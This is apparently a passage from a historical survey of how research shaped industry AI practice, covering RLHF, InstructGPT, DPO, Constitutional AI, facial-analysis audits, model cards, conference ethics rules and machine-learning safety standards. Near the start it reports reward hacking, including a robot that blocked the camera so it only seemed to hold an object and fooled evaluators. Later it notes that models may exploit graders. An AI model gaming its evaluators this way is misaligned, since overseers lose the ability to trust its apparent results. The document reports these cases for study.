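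They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reported that the company's staff had spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a less elegant backflip.

Some failures resembled those in *Concrete Problems*. In one test, the researchers derived the comparisons from the game's true score instead of asking people, and supplied them all at the start of training. A program trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. OpenAI also described a robot that was supposed to pick up an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding it. This fooled the evaluators until the researchers added lines to the picture to show depth.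 A reward learned from human judgement can therefore repeat the errors in that judgement.

OpenAI and DeepMind both presented learning from human preferences as safety research. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), came out the day before OpenAI's and described a team dedicated to technical AI safety. The paper, whose authors all worked for companies, was published that year at NIPS, the conference now called NeurIPS.

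Conferences had contributed to the method before 2017, although most accounts of RLHF start with the companies. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm took the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and co-authors from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected feedback much as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had proposed at NIPS in 2012. The earlier work dealt with simpler tasks, and Wilson's group used simulated human answers in its experiments. The companies' main contribution was to make the approach work with deep networks and real people at a low cost.

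### InstructGPT

OpenAI then moved from games to text. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people compared summaries instead of clips. A model trained on their choices wrote news summaries that people rated above human-written reference summaries, after the researchers controlled for length.

The next step was a general assistant. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, had learned to predict the next word of internet text. Asked to write a story about a frog, it might reply with more story requests, because a web page could continue that way. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to make GPT-3 do what the user asked. They hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, and worked in three steps.

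First, labellers wrote good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a reward model learned from these pairs with the same preference formula as in 2017. Third, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn a higher reward on another 31,000 prompts. The quantity it maximised was roughly

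r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives this answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability after the first step. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and β sets its strength. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers that happen to get high scores.

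The researchers called the result InstructGPT. In the main comparison, labellers preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

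This test measured the labellers' preferences, which the model had also been trained to satisfy. Ouyang and colleagues therefore recruited other labellers who had produced no training data, and these labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often. The result also held for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. However, the labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on only about 73 per cent of comparisons.

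### Release before review

OpenAI began selling access to the models through an API before peer review was complete. The API let customers' software send prompts to a model.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI offers an early InstructGPT, trained only to imitate written answers |
| 27 January 2022 | OpenAI makes InstructGPT models the default on its API |
| 4 March 2022 | OpenAI's researchers post the preprint |
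| 28 November to 9 December 2022 | NeurIPS 2022, which accepted the paper, takes place |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Customers were therefore using InstructGPT by default five weeks before the preprint came out and ten months before the conference. Reviewers had accepted the paper by the time ChatGPT appeared, but OpenAI had long since decided to use human feedback in its products. OpenAI's January announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), called InstructGPT the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. It lists the 2017 paper as a preprint, although NIPS had published it more than four years earlier. People often copy references without updating them, but the conference's approval does not seem to have mattered much to OpenAI.

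According to a footnote in the announcement, the models on the API had learned from the same human feedback, but by a "similar but slightly different training method". OpenAI later explained that these models imitated answers that people had written or had given the top rating, without the reinforcement learning described in the paper. Many users, including specialists, had assumed for months that the models they were studying were trained with RLHF. A later API model did use reinforcement learning.

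The earlier research still meets most criteria for influence, as it came first and OpenAI cited it. The preference formula is weaker evidence because any group that knew some statistics could have chosen it. Shared staff explain the connection better, since Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, and Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in between. OpenAI might have built InstructGPT from its own researchers' knowledge even if they had never submitted the 2017 paper to a conference.

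### A simpler method from a university

Researchers at Stanford University developed direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues posted *Direct Preference Optimization* as a preprint in May 2023 and presented it at NeurIPS that December.

Their derivation starts from the penalised reward that InstructGPT maximised. For any reward r, the model that maximises it has an exact formula:

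π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is a number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are far too many possible answers. But the formula also works in reverse, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The preference formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for both and cancels out. That leaves

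P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x))]))

Suppose β is 0.5, and training has so far multiplied the probability of answer A by 2.72 and divided that of answer B by 2.72. The two logarithms are 1 and −1, so the reward difference is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a labeller prefers A. If the labeller did prefer A, training raises the predicted probability further by making A more likely relative to B. The method needs only ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of comparisons.

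Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or outperformed existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning. They left open how well models trained with DPO handle unfamiliar prompts, and whether training for too long makes their answers worse. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with making training much simpler and more stable.

Companies adopted DPO. Meta, for example, listed it among the methods it used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. This is stronger evidence of academic influence than InstructGPT, because university researchers without a product changed how a large company trained its models. It is weaker evidence of the influence of peer review, because developers could read the preprint and try the method for more than six months before the conference. DPO also suited engineers who already wanted to train on human preferences but found reinforcement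 learning awkward, so its inventors did not have to persuade them that the goal was worthwhile.

### Written principles in place of some labels

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff including Amodei, released *Constitutional AI* as a preprint in December 2022. It describes a method that replaces some of the human feedback in RLHF with feedback from a model. The developers write a short list of principles, which they call a constitution. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replace human labels on harmful content. People still judge which answers are more helpful.

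Anthropic's researchers gave several reasons for the change. They wanted AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and anyone to be able to read the rules behind a model's behaviour. An earlier assistant had often avoided difficult questions, and they wanted the new one to explain its objections instead. They also wanted to change a model's goals without collecting new labels each time, which saves time and money.

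Anthropic invented Constitutional AI and used it to train its chatbot Claude, without needing a conference to accept a paper on it first. DPO's inventors at Stanford had to rely on other people reading their paper and adopting the method. Constitutional AI still built on published research, since it cites the 2017 paper for the method it partly replaces. Amodei and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, were among Anthropic's founders.

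### Better products or safer ones

Critics argue that RLHF spread because it made products better, not because it made them safer. Much of what OpenAI published supports them. When a user asked for something harmful, the training prioritised helpfulness, and Ouyang and colleagues left the question of refusals to later work. They wrote that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models was that they usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when asked for toxic text it was much worse. It showed no improvement on tests of bias. Fortune (2022) reported the concern that someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist, but also reported that test customers much preferred its answers.

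However, the commercial and safety goals overlap. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. This makes the product better for customers and also safer, since a false answer about a medicine, for example, could cause harm. The same training can teach a model to refuse requests if labellers reward refusals.

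The effect on the model's abilities probably mattered more than either side's motives. Ouyang and colleagues called any loss of ability that comes with safer behaviour an "alignment tax", and warned that companies might not adopt a method with a high one. RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some standard tests of reading and translation, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. OpenAI could then adopt it without giving up much that customers valued. The success of RLHF therefore gives little reason to expect companies to adopt a safety method that makes their products worse, as adversarial training does.

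Some critics argue that the research did harm. Christiano, who had since left OpenAI, defended his work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), but warned against treating every advance in RLHF as an advance in safety. One commenter replied that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI development as much as an extra $10 billion of investment. Another commenter doubted that the research made such a difference, because the team behind ChatGPT specialised in reinforcement learning and would have built RLHF or something equally good anyway.

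Neither commenter could measure this, and the $10 billion is only a guess. But the models that OpenAI made its default in January 2022 partly support the second view. They had learned by imitating good answers, without reinforcement learning, yet OpenAI thought them good enough to replace GPT-3. Without RLHF, companies could have sold useful assistants trained in this simpler way, though they might have been less polished than ChatGPT. The same reasoning limits how much credit the 2017 paper deserves for making chatbots safer.

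### Rewards without human comparisons

The 2025 book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still describes the three steps of InstructGPT as the basic pipeline: train a model that can follow questions, collect human preferences for a reward model, and then optimise the language model. But human comparisons are now only one possible source of the reward. In Constitutional AI, some of the reward comes from a model that applies written principles, and in other training it comes from a program that checks the answer.

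OpenAI sells a service of this last kind. According to its developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer writes a grader that scores answers for accuracy, style, safety or anything else measurable. The system samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the model towards the better ones. A grader works well for mathematics or code, where a program can check the result, and nobody has to compare thousands of answers by hand. For other tasks, the customer again has to express a goal as a formula, and the model may learn to exploit whatever the formula leaves out.

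## Audits, model documentation and ethics rules, 2018 to 2021

RLHF reached customers through companies whose own researchers had developed it. From 2018, researchers also influenced companies from outside by publishing the error rates of named products. Others proposed standard documents for models and datasets, and NeurIPS started asking its authors about the harm their work might do. Much of this happened at a new conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, which first met in February 2018 as FAT* and was later renamed FAccT.

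### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a paper at the first meeting, tested software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is a woman or a man. It compared products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Joy Buolamwini was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Timnit Gebru worked for Microsoft when the study exposed failures in the company's product.

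Existing collections of test photographs contained few people with dark skin. In one released by the US government, only 4.4 per cent of the people were darker-skinned women. A program that misclassified a third of these women would lose about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy, which a buyer might not notice.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and the portraits were public. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker, and ran the photographs through the three products in April and May 2017.

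| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. IBM's product misclassified about 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. However, the paper mislabels these error rates. It defines them as the share of a program's "woman" or "man" answers that were wrong, but its other numbers fit only if the error rates are the share of each group that got a wrong answer. The conference's reviewers evidently missed this mistake, which does not affect the main finding.

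The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the result. To check, the researchers looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. But skin colour may not have been the direct cause. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) changed the skin colour in photographs and found that this made little difference to the classifications. They suspected instead that the cause was differences in the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks.

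### Comparing companies that were and were not named

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the three companies a copy of the paper, with the company names removed, on 19 December 2017. The *New York Times* reported the results on 9 February 2018, two weeks before the conference talk. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They also tested two companies the first study had left out, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. The table gives the difference in error rate between each product's worst and best groups, in percentage points.

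| Company | In the first study? | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 |

The evidence that *Gender Shades* influenced companies is stronger than for most papers, because the re-test measured what the products did, which is more informative than a citation or a promise. The three companies might have closed the gap anyway, since face analysis was improving everywhere in those years. But Amazon had the same general technology and at least as much money, and in August 2018 its product had a gap close to those of IBM and Face++ fifteen months earlier. The researchers had not shared their set of photographs with anyone, which made it harder for companies to prepare for the test. IBM and Microsoft also referred to *Gender Shades*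 when they announced their new versions.

The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The comparison group was small, with only these two companies, and the researchers did not choose them at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study, so Kairos already knew about it. The paper also contained enough information for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its product to that set. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own work.

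A later re-test, *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), offers some independent support. Its researchers trained a new classifier without those portraits, and the classifier's errors followed the 2017 pattern more closely than those of the then-current Amazon and Microsoft products. Ordinary training still produced the gap, which suggests that the companies had done something specific to reduce it.

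IBM's announcement also shows why a company's own figures need checking. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, but it counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 per cent. Raji and Buolamwini measured an error rate of 16.97 per cent.

Publicity about Gender Shades seems to have done more than the conference to get companies to fix their facial analysis software. IBM released its new version the day before the study was presented. Raji and Buolamwini thought it mattered that Gender Shades named several competitors at once, since none of them would want to be the last to fix the problem. Peer review may have made the results harder to dismiss, but no company has said so.

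### Face recognition and the police

Deciding whether a face is female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. A recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

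NIST tested face recognition algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), running 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. A factor of 100 would mean, for example, that a system wrongly matches 1 pair in 10,000 from one country and 1 pair in 100 from another. False-negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. With good photographs, false positives were most common among people from East and West Africa and East Asia, although several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

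Grother and colleagues at NIST named Buolamwini's thesis and *Actionable Auditing* among the work that motivated their study, which is good evidence that academic research influenced a government body. They also pointed out that many critics had cited the two studies as proof that face recognition was inaccurate, although neither had tested face recognition. They faulted many academic studies for setting a separate threshold for each group, when most systems apply one threshold to everybody. Setting thresholds so that false positives are equally common in each group hides the largest differences.

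The report did not settle the argument, because the algorithms varied so much that critics and vendors could both find support in it. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents vendors, said the report's most significant finding was that the technology works far better across racial groups than the press had reported. Amazon had not submitted its software, Rekognition, so neither side could use the report to judge that product.

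Three companies changed their face recognition policies in June 2020, within three weeks of the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM left the face recognition market on 8 June (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Its letter to the congressional sponsors of a police reform bill (IBM, 2020) mentioned Floyd's death and called for audited bias tests, but did not mention any particular study. On 10 June Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year, and gave Congress's readiness to regulate as its reason in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Microsoft then said it would not sell face recognition to American police until there was a national law on its use.

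The protests are the most likely cause of the timing, because the research was already more than a year old. Reuters noted in *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* that critics had relied on the finding about gender and that Amazon had disputed the research. The audits gave campaigners specific numbers and a product to name, but Amazon had withstood that criticism until the protests began. The decisions also cost the companies fairly little. None of the three was a major supplier to police, and Microsoft had no American police departments as customers (O'Brien, 2020, *Microsoft joins Amazon, IBM in pausing face scans for police*).

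Amazon extended its ban in May 2021 without giving a reason. Computer Weekly later reported that a Justice Department inventory listed the FBI as a user of Rekognition. Microsoft went further in June 2022 and stopped offering new customers software that infers gender, age or emotion from a face. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested the gender function. Microsoft explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that such predictions could expose people to stereotyping and discrimination. The measured accuracy gap between groups was small by then, so accuracy alone cannot have been the reason.

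### Model cards and datasheets

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a preprint of October 2018 that FAT* published in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with every model they release. This would disclose the kind of information that outside audits uncover. Most of the group worked at Google, including Gebru, who had joined the company by then. Another co-author, Deborah Raji, also co-wrote *Actionable Auditing*.

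A model card has nine sections. The most distinctive part is the results, which the developer should report separately, as *Gender Shades* had done, for each relevant group and for combinations such as older women. The developer also has to say on the card which uses the model is unsuitable for. The developer of a smile detector, for example, should warn buyers against using it to judge how people feel.

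*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and six co-authors released as a preprint in March 2018, lists similar questions about the data: why it was collected and who paid, what it contains and what is missing, how the collectors obtained and labelled it, whether the people in it consented, and who will correct mistakes. The name comes from the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components.

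After *Gender Shades*, IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but nobody had asked the people in them for consent to use their faces in face recognition research. A model card reporting equal accuracy for every group would not have revealed this lack of consent.

OpenAI was an early adopter of the format, posting a model card with its language model GPT-2 in November 2019 and citing Mitchell and colleagues as the inspiration. In the card, OpenAI warned against uses that require the text to be true and listed the thousand websites that supplied the most training data. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, made the card the standard front page for each model. Companies almost certainly got the idea from Mitchell and colleagues' paper, given the cards' name, headings and citations.

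They kept some sections and dropped others. The table compares the proposal with reports on large language models and with the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

| Section of a model card | Reports on large language models | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Usually present, but often without size or design | Yes |
| Intended use | Usually present | Yes |
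| Metrics and test data | Present for selected tests | Yes |
| Factors, and results by group | Rare, apart from a few bias tests | Yes, for groups the system is meant for |
| Training data | Often a sentence or two | Yes, in detail |
| Ethical considerations, caveats | Present, and often much longer | Yes, as foreseeable risks |

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company that stopped documenting its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training method and how the company had assembled its data, citing competition and safety. Meta's card for Llama 2 that year described the data only in general terms. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten companies on 100 questions. The companies averaged 37 and did particularly badly on data. Mitchell and colleagues had accepted that a developer might be unable to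 disclose its training data, and asked for only basic details in that case.

Smaller developers documented different things from large companies. Liang, Rajani and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face for *What's Documented in AI?* (2024). Developers most often filled in the section on training, and rarely filled in those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. This may be partly because Hugging Face's software can write the training details automatically, while finding a model's limitations takes extra work. Large companies have staff to run tests and more reason to keep their data secret.

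Results by group also became harder to report. The portraits of members of parliament divide into four groups and every answer is right or wrong, but a chatbot answers millions of different questions, usually with no information about who is asking. The longer system cards that AI companies now publish with new models mainly cover misuse and dangerous abilities.

The EU's AI Act requires much of the documentation that companies had dropped. Annex IV calls for "datasheets" that describe the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it. Engineers used the word long before 2018, but not usually for data, and these items match the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets*. The wording was already in the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, so the idea reached the draft law while the paper was still a preprint that only a workshop had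 accepted. *Communications of the ACM* published the final version that December. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models also cover training data, and the EU's code of practice provides a form for recording this information. However, most of the information required by the Act goes to regulators, whereas anyone could read a model card.

### Audits inside a company

A card describes a finished model, by which time a company may be reluctant to cancel the release. Raji, Smart and colleagues, again mostly at Google, set out a procedure for checking a product earlier in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, at FAT* in January 2020. It has five stages:

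1. **Scoping.** The auditors compare the planned use with the company's principles and list who might be harmed.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who is building the system and who it will affect, and interview staff about how decisions are made.
3. **Collecting documents.** The product team supplies its records, including a model card and datasheets.
4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity.
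5. **Reflection.** They write a plan for reducing the risks, along with a record of the design decisions. The company then decides whether to release the product.

Raji and colleagues took parts of their internal audit method from older industries. The ranking of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, which engineers have used on aircraft and weapons since the mid-twentieth century, and the record of decisions resembles one that medical device makers must keep. An internal team can see code and data that an outsider cannot, but it works for the company it is checking, and the researchers recognised that this could bias its conclusions.

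The procedure's influence is much harder to trace than that of model cards, because companies seldom publish their internal audits. The AI Act lets many developers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, but the EU had used that approach for other products for decades.

### GPT-2 and the rules for authors

Publishing a model can do harm, but until 2019 machine-learning researchers had few rules about when to withhold one. On 14 February that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

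Many academics objected because they could not check OpenAI's claims without the model, and some thought the company was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Others argued that secrecy would help attackers more than defenders. Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington trained a similar model, Grover, and reported in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* that Grover was the best detector of its own articles. They recommended releasing such models to researchers. OpenAI's supporters replied that a delay gave people time to study misuse, and that it was better to practise on a fairly harmless model than to wait for a dangerous one.

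OpenAI could not have delayed the full GPT-2 much longer, because in August two recent master's graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of evidence could mean that the danger was small, that the delay worked, or that nobody had detected the misuse. OpenAI had issued its GPT-2 paper as a company report, so no conference took part in the decision.

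Conferences could set conditions for the papers they published. In 2018, Brent Hecht and others in an Association for Computing Machinery group proposed that reviewers should expect authors to discuss the harms of their work as well as the benefits. NeurIPS adopted a version of this in 2020, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society. Authors could write that this did not apply to them. If reviewers had ethical concerns about a technically strong paper, the programme chairs could refer it to specialists and reject it.

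Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read a sample of 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021). The statements covered subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but varied widely in how specific they were. Some named a group that might suffer and explained how, while others mentioned possible misuse in general terms. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers in *AI Ethics Statements* (2022). They concluded that authors needed clearer guidance and better incentives, because a careful account of a paper's dangers brought them little benefit and might have invited criticism.

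Neither study could show that the requirement changed anyone's research. Authors normally wrote the statement after finishing the work, too late to choose a safer project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won an award at NeurIPS 2020, discussed misuse, bias and energy use at length. But OpenAI had begun offering the model to customers in June, six months before the conference.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors report whether they have discussed limitations and possible negative effects, whether people consented to the use of their data, how much computing the work took and what any hired workers earned. They can answer "no" and explain why. The questions are easier to answer and review than the open-ended statement, but authors can also answer them more mechanically. NeurIPS also asked for documentation in its new datasets track, and recommended datasheets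 as one way to provide it. This request was easier to enforce than most companies' promises, because NeurIPS could reject the paper.

### Google and the "stochastic parrots" paper

Employers also have rules for authors, which apply before a paper reaches a conference. In 2020 Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. The paper criticised the race to build larger language models. They argued that such models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudices from internet text and misled readers by writing fluently without understanding. They also warned that developers were collecting more data than anyone could document. Google was building such models for its products.

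The team submitted the paper to FAccT that autumn. In November, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. On 2 December, she said that the company had dismissed her.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's account in a message to staff. He said the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the reviewers had found it ignored recent work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. He said Gebru had then set conditions for staying, including learning who had reviewed the paper, and had offered to agree on a leaving date if Google did not meet them. Google had refused and accepted what it called her resignation. Another manager told her that it would take effect immediately because of an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities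 that she had written.

Gebru denied having resigned. She said she had offered to discuss a departure date after her holiday, but Google cut off her access before she could. She also said the company would not tell her who had criticised the paper or let her answer them properly. Several Google researchers said internal reviewers normally looked for trade secrets and did not judge how well a paper covered earlier work. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter.

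Both sides agree that Google asked for the paper's withdrawal and that Gebru set conditions. They disagree about whether those conditions amounted to a resignation and whether the review was an ordinary quality check. Later that December, the journalists Jeffrey Dastin and Paresh Dave reported that Google had added an extra review that year for papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. Their report makes it less likely that Google was concerned only with missing references, but it does not establish why managers objected to this paper.

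FAccT's reviewers accepted "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and the conference published it in March 2021. The paper has four names on it, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, and a note that some of its seven authors were required by their employer to remove their names. Google had dismissed Mitchell in February, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

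Google could not suppress "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", partly because Emily Bender, a co-author, did not work there and could publish it anyway. The dispute also brought the paper far more readers than most conference papers get. If all of a paper's authors work for the same company, managers can stop it before submission. Reviewers then never see it, and outsiders cannot count how often this happens.

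## University researchers and standards committees, 2018 to 2026

A chatbot company can adopt a method as soon as someone posts it online. Makers of cars, aircraft, medical devices and industrial machinery usually have to convince an assessor or regulator that a product is safe, and both sides rely on technical standards to decide what evidence is enough. A new method therefore has little effect on these products until a committee includes it in a standard. From 2018, university researchers developed ways to assure machine learning in such products while several committees wrote standards on the same subject.

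### Why learned models did not fit IEC 61508

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the basic standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical or programmable equipment working correctly. It covers systems such as a factory's emergency shutdown. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that several industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for cars. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022), engineers worldwide follow IEC 61508, although the EU has not made it a harmonised standard.

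The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency stop, must fail on fewer than 1 in 10 demands at SIL 1 and fewer than 1 in 10,000 at SIL 4. Engineers can estimate this rate for a relay that wears out. Software fails because someone made a mistake in it, so the standard lists software development methods and states how strongly it recommends each one at each level.

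The 2010 edition mentions AI in two places. Section C.3.9, which *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes, calls AI a very efficient aid to forecasting and correcting faults, because its rules "might be derived directly from the specifications". The committee seems to have had in mind programs whose rules people write down, not networks that learn from data. A table in Part 3 covers the use of AI to correct faults. According to *AI at work* (2021), the table neither recommends this nor advises against it at SIL 1, and advises against it at the higher levels. An engineer can still use the method at those levels after justifying it to the assessor. Neither passage deals with a network that performs the safety function itself, for example by spotting a person in front of a car. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) found no technical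 document with concrete requirements for such a system.

Engineers who write ordinary safety software start from a specification, break it down into requirements for each module, and write code to meet them. They then check that every requirement has a test and that the tests run every line of code. A neural network's code does simple arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. No line of code describes what a pedestrian looks like, and developers use machine learning to detect pedestrians because nobody can write that description. Processing a single photograph runs nearly all of the network's code, so a test that covers every line reveals almost nothing. Retraining the network on new photographs changes its behaviour without changing the code.

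Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argued that choosing methods by safety integrity level (SIL) can hardly work for machine learning. They proposed using assurance cases instead, which are structured arguments like the safety cases shown in York's notation. They also took the proposal to a workshop with manufacturers, members of standards committees and Germany's statutory accident insurers, who would have to accept it.

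### A survey and three workshops

Researchers in this field mostly met at small workshops attached to larger conferences. WAISE began in 2018 at SAFECOMP, a long-running European conference on computer safety. In 2019, SafeAI began at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI, two of the main AI conferences. Reviewers for these workshops accepted papers that might have seemed too close to engineering for a machine-learning conference and too close to AI for a safety conference.

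In May 2019 Rob Ashmore of Britain's defence research laboratory and Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson of the University of York posted a survey called *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*. It divided development into managing data, training a model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage it listed the properties that engineers should aim for, the methods available and the unsolved problems. Data, for example, should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* published it two years later.

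By then York had already built on it in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues' *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which the university issued in February 2021 and which uses the same four properties of data. Calinescu and Paterson worked on both documents. Five of the six AMLAS researchers had presented an early version of its argument patterns at SafeAI in 2020. The workshops therefore helped York to develop the method, but York published the full guidance itself, without first publishing it in a journal.

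### AMLAS, from a zebra crossing to test results

AMLAS is a six-stage procedure with a set of templates. Each stage produces documents, and the templates show how to arrange them into a safety case. AMLAS deals mainly with models that learn from labelled examples and do not change after training. It covers only the learned component. The safety requirements for the whole system, such as a car or scanner, have to come from elsewhere, and the argument rests on the assumption that they are correct.

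Hawkins and colleagues illustrate several of the stages with a self-driving car that approaches a pedestrian crossing.

In stage 1, safety engineers decide what the car needs from the component. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component has to identify people on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. This requirement would be the same for any technology. It can be less demanding if a second sensor or a human driver provides a backup, but the engineers have to allow for drivers who trust the automation too much.

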